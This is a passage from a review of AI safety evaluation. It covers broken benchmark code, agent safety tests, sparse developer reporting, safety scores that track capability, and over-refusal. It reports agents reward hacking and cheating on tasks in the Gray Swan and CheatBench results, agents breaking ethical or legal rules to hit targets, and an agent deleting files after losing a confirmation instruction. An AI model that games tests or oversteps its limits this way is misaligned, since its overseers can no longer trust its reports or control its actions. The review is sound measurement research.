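*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the code for published safety benchmarks runs. The team examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Two doctoral researchers separately followed the instructions for each repository, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs, and the team kept the better result. Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without modification. Four of the 31 had no public code, so the share among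 those with code was about 44%.

Users often have to repair the rest themselves. A major update to OpenAI's software library, for example, broke benchmarks that had not specified which version they needed. Two teams that fix such a problem differently may get different scores for the same model.

Chu and colleagues then found that benchmarks by prominent authors had more citations for their age, as did benchmarks with code that ran immediately. Citations had no clear relationship with two standard measures of code quality, one for style and errors and one for how easy the code is to maintain. Prominent authors did not write noticeably better code either.

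This is the most direct evidence in these inventories that convenience attracts attention, but it concerns how easy a test is to run, which differs from how easy the property is to measure. Even a simple list of questions may come with broken code. Popularity may also lead to working code, because popular benchmarks have more users to report faults. With 31 benchmarks, it is hard to separate these explanations or to rule out that prominent authors chose more important problems.

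Solanke writes that the most visible benchmarks cluster around "historically tractable or canonical risks". This is plausible, but the catalogue does not rate how tractable each risk is.

### Newer tests for AI agents

Solanke's catalogue has 57 benchmarks from 2023 and fewer from each later year, which Solanke interprets as a move from rapid growth to consolidation. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found two agent benchmarks from 2023 and 40 in total by early 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. The decline in Solanke's catalogue may partly reflect delays in cataloguing recent work, or a shift of effort from chatbots to agents.

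The new tests evaluate agents, which act as well as write, so they cover risks that older tests could not. AgentHarm gives a model tools and harmful tasks that take several steps. GPT-4o completed about half the tasks without a jailbreak. ToolEmu tests for accidents during legitimate work, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and even the safest agent tested had such failures in 23.9% of cases. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target, and some leading models did so even though they recognised the violation.

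Li and colleagues sorted the 40 benchmarks into ten categories of risk and found broad coverage. Two of the categories, misaligned goals and loss of human control, are close to the concerns that the general benchmarks compared with the EU's Code of Practice hardly tested. The benchmarks still test harm from outside, through malicious users or planted instructions, more often than harm that begins within the agent. Most run in simulated environments with limited tools.

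One neglected failure arises within the agent, without an attacker. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its working notes and replaces them with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may start deleting files without asking. Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this type. A test for this failure must run until the agent summarises its notes, so it is slower and more expensive to run than a list of harmful requests.

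A larger number of tests has not produced agreement about which models are safe. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10. With m rankings, the average correlation between pairs of them is:

r = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

For four rankings, this gives (0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.2. A model that did well on one benchmark was, if anything, slightly more likely to do badly on another, but chance could easily produce this result.

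The four benchmarks can disagree without being bad tests, because they cover three different risks. A model may reliably refuse to help criminals but still follow instructions hidden in an email. But a developer who reports only one benchmark can choose which model looks safest. Anyone who wants to know whether the tests are reliable would need to compare several benchmarks for the same risk.

### What a count of benchmarks leaves out

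The inventories differ in their dates, search methods and definitions of safety, but all show that published tests mostly use prepared inputs and examine the model without its users, so this skew in method is fairly certain. The inventories make it harder to infer how much effort or protection each risk receives.

Any count of tests overrepresents inexpensive ones. Suppose a funder spends $200,000 on 20 sets of prompts and $800,000 on a year-long study of how a chatbot affects its users. In an inventory that includes everything, 95% of the tests would be prompt sets, although 80% of the money went to the study. An inventory compiled by searching for the word "benchmark" might leave out the study.

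Extra tests for the same risk bring diminishing returns. A fiftieth toxicity test may add very little. One good test can be enough to reveal a dangerous ability, so when a risk has few tests, it is useful to ask whether any of them would catch a model that poses it.

Developers keep some of their most sensitive tests confidential, partly because publishing questions about biological weapons could help people who want to build them. The public record may therefore make the field look more neglectful of severe risks than it is. It can also make the field look better prepared than it is. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models and works with governments and leading developers, warned in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that policymakers and companies overestimate how many high-quality safety evaluations exist and underestimate how long new ones take to develop.

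## What developers report, and the reasons they give

Inventories list the tests that exist. Developers' reports show which results they choose to publish about their own models, and interviews give some direct evidence of why.

### How much developers publish about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared developers' own reports with the work of outsiders. They collected the documents that accompanied 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources, mostly third-party papers and leaderboards. They then scored the coverage of seven subjects from 0 to 3:

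- 0: nothing, or only a generic reference to the subject
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation or repeat it

For energy use and financial cost, a developer could earn 1 point by naming only the hardware or the running time, since a reader could use either to estimate them. Two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

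First-party reports, those by a model's own developer, averaged 0.77, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. The first-party averages for each type of developer were 0.77 for academic groups, 0.56 for companies, 0.56 for non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies. The overall first-party average looks odd because it equals the highest of these four, when it should be lower.

The two sets of figures seem to differ because they cover different documents. The averages by type of developer use only the release documents, which have 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores averaging 0.56. The overall figure apparently also includes about 200 scores from reports that developers published later. Those scores would need to average about 2 to raise the overall average to 0.77, which is plausible because Reuel and colleagues found the later reports more comprehensive. The overall average matches the academic average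 by coincidence.

More than half of the gap between the developers' average score of 0.56 and the third-party average of 2.64 comes from subjects that developers did not cover, and the rest comes from less detailed descriptions. Of the 1,302 release scores, 873 are zeros for subjects the developer left out. Where developers did report something, they averaged about 1.7. The third-party average contains hardly any such zeros, because an outsider who never tests a model for privacy leaves no document to score. Apart from some papers that team members added by hand, the third-party papers were also all peer-reviewed, and reviewers usually insist on a description of methods.

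The lack of reported results still matters to anyone deciding whether to use a model, and how often developers report nothing varies greatly by subject. The averages below weight each type of developer by its number of models.

| Subject | Release reports covering it | Average release score | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.92 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.54 | 164 |
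| Energy and carbon | 41% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.12 | 0 |

Developers and third parties both evaluate sensitive content, such as hate speech and violent material, more than any other topic. It accounts for about half of all third-party scores, although a leaderboard that tests 50 models counts as 50 scores. The people who label training data and screen harmful material get the least coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) covered them, and no third party did, since outsiders can't easily find out whom a company hired or what it paid.

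### The decline in reporting

Developers have also come to report less. Combining the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Energy and carbon | Labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
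| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Energy reporting declined the most. Reuel and colleagues say the decline began in the third quarter of 2023, but the quarterly average had already dropped from 2.25 to 0.50 over the year before. The average then stayed roughly level until the end of 2024 and fell again in 2025.

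*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found the same trend in a different dataset, which covers 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. It also weighted disclosure by use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). Models with no published information about their environmental impact, not even details that would allow an estimate, accounted for 84% of language-model use, while models with direct disclosure accounted for 2%.

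Part of the decline may reflect a change in who releases models. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on energy across eight releases, while Anthropic and Mistral averaged 0 across nine and eleven. If companies that score low release a growing share of models, the average falls even if no company changes what it reports. But some developers did start reporting less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

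Average scores partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Energy fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labour stayed at zero. Only 11 models were released that quarter, so a few unusually thorough reports could account for the rise.

### What the interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why developers report what they do. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation, so not all of them could speak as developers.

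One company employee said that sensitive content gets more attention because it is "easier to formulate and crystallize and measure", at least once the evaluator has settled on a cultural background. The same employee called the other subjects "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Another company employee said that new evaluation frameworks take a long time to design, and a non-profit employee cited a shortage of research staff.

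Other answers concerned reputation, politics and business interests, and had little to do with measurement. An academic said that companies focus on toxic output because it fits their models of corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputation. A company employee said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority in the current political climate, and that "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another employee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad.

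These statements are unusually frank, but they come from a small group recruited through the research team's contacts and referrals. Interviewers showed participants charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain them, which encourages people to construct reasons after the fact. One member of the team chose the quotations. The interviews show that these motives exist, but not how common they are.

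The interview guide also included rating questions on each subject's importance and feasibility. Published ratings from a larger group would allow a much better test of whether ease of measurement guides attention.

### Difficulty and interest as causes

A simple model helps to separate the two kinds of explanation. Suppose a developer publishes a result only when:

V − H > C

V is the value to a developer of publishing a result, such as winning customers or complying with a law. H is the expected damage from a bad result or from revealing a secret, and C is the cost of making the measurement. A missing result may mean that the measurement is too difficult (C is high) or that the developer has little interest in publishing it (V − H is low). If reporting falls while C stays the same, interest must have fallen.

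Both explanations predict that developers will report sensitive content, because it is fairly easy to measure and important to a company's reputation, so reporting it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Energy use is more informative. Developers have measured and published it before, and there is little sign that measuring it has become harder. In a regression that adjusted for region, openness and other factors, the odds of scoring higher on energy were roughly four times as high for academic and non-profit groups as for companies. These groups usually have less money, so cost is unlikely to stop large companies from reporting energy use.

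Even outsiders can make rough estimates of training emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) did so for 292 models whose developers had published a total. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, and 82% within a factor of three. A developer with its own electricity records should be able to do better. Yet only 2,422 of the more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face have an entry for carbon emissions. Many repositories on the site belong to hobbyists, so this count reflects general habits more than the practices of large companies.

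The emissions from a unit of electricity depend on where a data centre gets its power, and interviewees complained that some computing providers won't say where their data centres are. That could explain why a developer gives no carbon figure, but the developer could still publish its electricity use.

More likely, V − H fell. As models grow, their energy use becomes more embarrassing, which fits the remark about a touchy subject. Commercial secrecy may also matter. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of companies' openness, the developers thought to use the most computing power are the least open about it. An energy figure would help rivals estimate how much they use.

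Financial cost is also easy to measure, since a company knows what it spent on computing, but the release reports that covered it gave little detail. They averaged about 1.2 out of 3, close to the score for merely naming the hardware.

Both causes probably affect the reporting of bias. One of the academics said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. The second claim is too strong, since third parties supplied 465 scores for bias, most of them for detailed evaluations. Outsiders can therefore test for bias, although Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed each report was, not whether its test was valid. The political explanation better fits a decline in reporting by companies that had once reported bias in detail.

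For privacy and labour, Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to a lack of reliable methods. This is plausible for privacy, where an evaluator has to find out what personal information a model has memorised without knowing everything in its training data. It is less convincing for labour. The psychological effects of screening violent material are hard to measure, which may explain the lack of good studies of workers' wellbeing. But a company can count the people it hired and state where they worked and how much they earned, which would be enough for a score of 2. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain why 92% of release reports omit the subject.

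The *Transparency Index* concludes that incentives account for "some, but not most" of companies' openness about models after release. Disclosure is highest for documents that regulators expect and that companies normally supply with a product, such as acceptable-use policies. Habit and the views of individual managers could explain some of the remaining variation.

This evidence complicates the claim that attention goes to what is easy to measure. Developers publish little about energy and money, though they can measure both, so ease of measurement is not enough to attract attention. None of the quoted interviewees reports abandoning a social-impact test to pursue a higher benchmark score. According to one employee, bias lost priority for political reasons, which could have happened even without capability benchmarks.

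### Capability benchmarks and responsible-AI benchmarks

Capability scores have clear commercial value, so the model above predicts that developers will publish them more readily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares seven prominent models on two lists of nine benchmarks. The capability list includes MMLU, tests of science and mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software. The responsible-AI list includes BBQ for social bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, and several tests of jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge.

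| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability entries (57%) and 5 of the 63 responsible-AI entries (8%). Stanford HAI concludes that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, while results on responsible AI remain sparse.

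The row for Grok 4.1 is incomplete. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), released with the model, gives results for three of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks. They are WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. The card gives no results for the nine capability benchmarks. Including this one missed document raises the responsible-AI total by more than half, to 8 of 63 (13%), and puts Grok 4.1 level with Claude Opus 4.5. The overall contrast remains large.

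The *AI Index* list also leaves out several safety tests for which xAI published results: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, a test of honesty under pressure called MASK, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. If each developer picks different safety tests, a table with nine fixed rows will be mostly empty even if every developer publishes a great deal. Such a table measures only the use of shared safety tests, which is narrower than the amount of safety reporting. The models in the *AI Index* table are also no longer current. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which covers a later model, includes WMDP and tests of virology, hacking and hallucination.

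Some of the published results were unflattering. The sycophancy rate was 7% for Grok 4 and 19% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering. Fear of looking bad therefore does not always stop a developer from publishing a result.

Stanford HAI gives both difficulty and inconsistent disclosure as reasons for the empty entries. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital tool, so a universal score is hard to devise. Difficulty is a weaker excuse for gaps in jailbreak and refusal results, because those tests apply more uniformly, but developers still differ in whether and how they report them.

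### Tests that stay inside the company

A developer may have run a test even where its entry is blank. Stanford HAI notes that leading developers conduct internal evaluations and have people probe models for failures, but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Developers sometimes publish results long after a model's release. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, according to Reuel and colleagues, and environmental data for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half.

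Reuel and colleagues found no report in which a developer said it had not evaluated one of the seven subjects, so readers can't tell whether a developer skipped a test, ran it and kept the result private, or planned to publish later. The study left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and Apollo Research because they concern other risks, such as biological weapons. Its averages therefore don't measure how thoroughly companies test for those risks, which some developers cover in separate reports for their most advanced models.

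Internal tests can be substantial, but outsiders are unlikely to spot mistakes in them. xAI tests refusals on a private set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. While preparing the model card for Grok 4.1, it found that the results in earlier cards came only from the English requests. It corrected the method and warned that the new figures were not comparable with the old ones. Because the requests are private, an outsider could not have found the error by rerunning the test.

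### How often anyone else checks a result

Public benchmarks allow independent checks, but such checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the data, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an independent tester. Of 213 results for GPT-5, for example, 186 came from parties other than OpenAI.

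Organisations that test the same model often report different scores. In 181 cases, several organisations had tested a model on the same benchmark with the same measure, and their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of them (52%). One source reported a score of 84.7% for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and another reported 98.9%.

Readers usually can't find out why. *Evaluation Cards* found that at least one basic setting, such as the limit on the length of a model's answer, was missing from 96.5% of the records. For 180 pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the third parties supplied 16.6% of them on average.

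Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure could mean that independent testers cover safety well, or that developers publish few results on shared safety benchmarks.

If developers report only eight of 1,000 safety pairs, the developer-only share can't exceed 0.8%, even if outsiders test each model just once and do it badly. The *AI Index* table makes some shortage of developer results likely. But *Evaluation Cards* draws on leaderboards, standard testing software and community contributions, and does not cover everything developers publish. It may miss scores that appear only in a model card, and a private test such as xAI's has no public benchmark under which to record the result.

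## Statistics of scores: do safety tests add information to capability tests?

Developers report far more capability results than safety results. This imbalance matters if an important property varies independently of capability, because readers then cannot tell from capability scores, however many are published, when that property gets worse. If safety and capability results always moved together, readers could infer how safe a model is from its mathematics score.

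Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, with 5 the strongest, and a safety test ranks the same models 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, with 5 the safest. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. Only the last two models' ranks differ, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The safety test adds little new information. If the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 instead, Σd² = 26 and ρ = −0.3. Capability is then a poor guide to safety, and skipping the safety test loses most of the information it could provide.

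A safety test can add information even when its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with capability scores. In the first case, the two most capable models swap places in the safety ranking, so a customer who chose between them on capability would pick the less safe one.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of correlation to check whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. The title means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

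They started with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. Finally, they reversed safety scores where needed so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

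The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the capability table, about what the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks would imply. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%. A few capability benchmarks therefore rank models in roughly the same order as a dozen, so evaluators who want a general ranking lose fairly little by concentrating on a few.

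The safety benchmarks varied much more.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
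| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, chance could easily produce correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4, so the results for Discrim-Eval and GCG are compatible with no relationship.

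A strongly negative correlation with capability protects against safetywashing, because a company can't improve its score just by building a more capable model. But it makes a ranking as predictable as a strongly positive one does, so anyone who knew the models' capability scores could guess most of their order on WMDP. The test becomes more informative when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, since the score should then depart from the trend.

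The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is an example. Suppose a model always states the same confidence, c, and is right with probability p. Its Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.098. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, which is much worse. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models on MMLU, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a metric based only on the first term correlated at 0.20.

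### Properties that improve with capability

A test can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. More capable models may really be better at recognising moral norms, in which case ETHICS scores should rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a property will probably improve anyway as companies build stronger models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse.

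This reply assumes that capability causes the improvement. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would create a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. But base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, still showed a correlation of 0.70 between capability and TruthfulQA scores, so safety training can't explain most of the relationship on that test.

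A rank correlation also doesn't show how fast a property improves. If five increasingly capable models make dangerous errors in 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, 9.7% and 9.6% of cases, safety and capability are perfectly correlated, but waiting for the next model would do little to reduce the errors. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much a safety score rises with capability. A model can also improve in one property without becoming safer overall. For example, a stronger model may make fewer factual errors but give more useful help to someone building a weapon.

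There is thus a good case for leaving a property to general progress when the property improves quickly, for reasons that will continue, and reaches an acceptable level in time. The correlation alone doesn't establish any of these conditions, but it does show that a higher score is weak evidence of separate safety work.

### Safety tests that contain reasoning tests

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work also finds that some safety scores partly reflect reasoning. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, analyses individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It extends the model of test-taking described earlier, in which the chance of success depends on a single ability. With two abilities, the usual formula is:

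P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

A model's abilities are θ₁ and θ₂, and b relates to the question's difficulty. The values a₁ and a₂ show how much each ability matters for that question. If a₁ is near zero and a₂ is large, the question mostly tests the second ability, whatever the benchmark is called.

Ai2 fitted its method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling any benchmark as a test of safety or reasoning. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite that includes several collections of harmful requests, so "safety" here probably refers mainly to a tendency to refuse such requests.

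Some benchmarks mixed safety with reasoning. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones, which check for excessive refusal, correlated more with reasoning. Scores on HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, correlated much less with safety than scores on its other questions did. Scores on BBQ, which tests social bias, correlated much more with reasoning than with safety.

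*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for BBQ. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, with average correlations that differed by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The paper cites a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. When asked who is strong, a model should choose "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo points out in TecnoAndroid that the opposite error is also possible, because a biased model that recognizes the trick will pass.

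BBQ's correlation with capability depends on which of its questions are used. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 for questions that give too little information to answer and 0.77 for questions that supply the missing facts. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from the second kind as a safety metric, because BBQ's creators had intended those questions only as a comparison for the first kind. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company that reports it may appear to be measuring bias while mostly adding another measure of reasoning.

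### Do tests with the same label agree?

Desai and colleagues examined 56 benchmarks using 53 models. They borrowed two checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires tests of different properties to give less similar results. The researchers set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four that were sensitive to the format of answers, which left 48.

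Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Scores on knowledge tests correlated with one another, but about as strongly with scores on reasoning tests. Summarisation was the exception. Many safety benchmarks failed even the first check. Correlations between pairs of bias tests, pairs of refusal tests and pairs of tests of the ability to detect unsafe content were often close to zero or negative.

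The team also predicted models' answers to individual questions, using either one shared ability for two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested excessive refusal. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other.

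Weak agreement between safety tests means that one test can't stand in for the others. A field that concentrates on a single bias benchmark therefore loses more information than one that concentrates on a single knowledge benchmark. As with the agent benchmarks, weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that comparing safety benchmarks in this way is ill-posed because they target different harms.

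The method of scoring also affected the rankings. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared label and a shared format each predicted agreement between benchmarks, and found coefficients of 0.138 for the label and 0.275 for the format. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests in which a language model judged free answers. The two effects are hard to separate completely because refusal tests may need such judges more often than reasoning tests do. Still, some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from convenient shared formats such as exact matching.

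Safety benchmarks share some structure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's ability on eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the results of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

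An average safety score can therefore be misleading. Five of the eight benchmarks mainly reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while one rewards it for answering harmless ones. A model that starts refusing more requests of both kinds might gain 10 points on each of the five and lose 10 on the one that rewards answering. Its average would rise by 5 points, even though it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

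The truthfulness factor may partly measure capability. TruthfulQA, which helps define the factor, closely tracked capability in 2024, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no general reasoning tests that could settle the question.

Many questions within these benchmarks are redundant. Model rankings from three tests of 25 questions each, under 2% of the total, correlated with the full results at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 on the three factors. Shorter tests could free time and money to measure properties that the existing suite does not cover.

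Safety tests translated from English raise a related problem. TecnoAndroid describes a second Stanford study that examines them. Like the work on 56 benchmarks, it was due to appear at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026. A jailbreak that fails in English may succeed in another language because the model's defences are weaker there or because a poor translation changed how difficult the request is. The researchers propose separating three things that a single score on a translated test combines: the model's general robustness, the difficulty of each request and the gap between languages.

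### Cheating as a separate property

Capability scores are an especially poor substitute for tests of whether an agent cheats. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

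The test uses 25 scenarios. Since 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of a scenario, Gray Swan must have run each one several times. More runs make the rate for those scenarios more precise, but the result still depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose.

Even low rates of cheating can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent has 20 independent chances and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, it has about a 15% probability of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992²⁰).

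OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's results, so those results alone don't show that cheating is unrelated to capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* provides more direct evidence. Every model that AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

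Greater capability can even give agents more opportunities to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in tasks that called for honest work. In one, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent that notices this clue cheats only if it tries to read the file. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models did. They also cheated less often when they found one, so weaker search skills can't fully explain why they cheated less overall.

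The nine current agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but rates also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every creative-writing run and in none of the software-engineering tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but always did in a drawing competition. A developer that tested only software engineering could miss a strong tendency to cheat elsewhere.

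### Whether rankings carry over

Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), but he also defends them. A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong, as the comparisons with the rebuilt ImageNet and with ImageNot showed.

That evidence covers accuracy at classifying images. For language models, the strong correlations between capability benchmarks extend the argument to knowledge and reasoning, although Hardt is less confident there. Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four where differences in prompting changed the format of models' answers. These averages are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets, and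 swapping two neighbours in one ranking of three cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

None of this shows that a capability ranking also holds for honesty, bias or resistance to manipulation. Even a ranking on cheating may change with the agent software. Phan and colleagues tested six models in their developers' own agent software and in a general-purpose alternative. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated least of the six in its developer's software, at 41.6%, and most in the alternative, at 96.6%. The rank correlation between the two sets of average rates is 0.03. Without Muse Spark it is 0.8, so the order of the other five was fairly stable.

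## Experiments and cases in which the score rose and something else did not

Comparing finished models can't show whether pursuing one score harms another property, because the models also differ in size, data and developer. Stronger evidence comes from training one model in several ways and testing each version, or from following a single product or benchmark over time. The neglected property may decline, which leaves users worse off. It may also stay level or improve more slowly than the score, in which case the score only overstates the progress.

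### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting plausible falsehoods as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the way benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing, however unsure the model is. For example, a model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

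Some school examinations deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers. If p is the probability that an answer is right and c is the penalty for a wrong one, the average gain from answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

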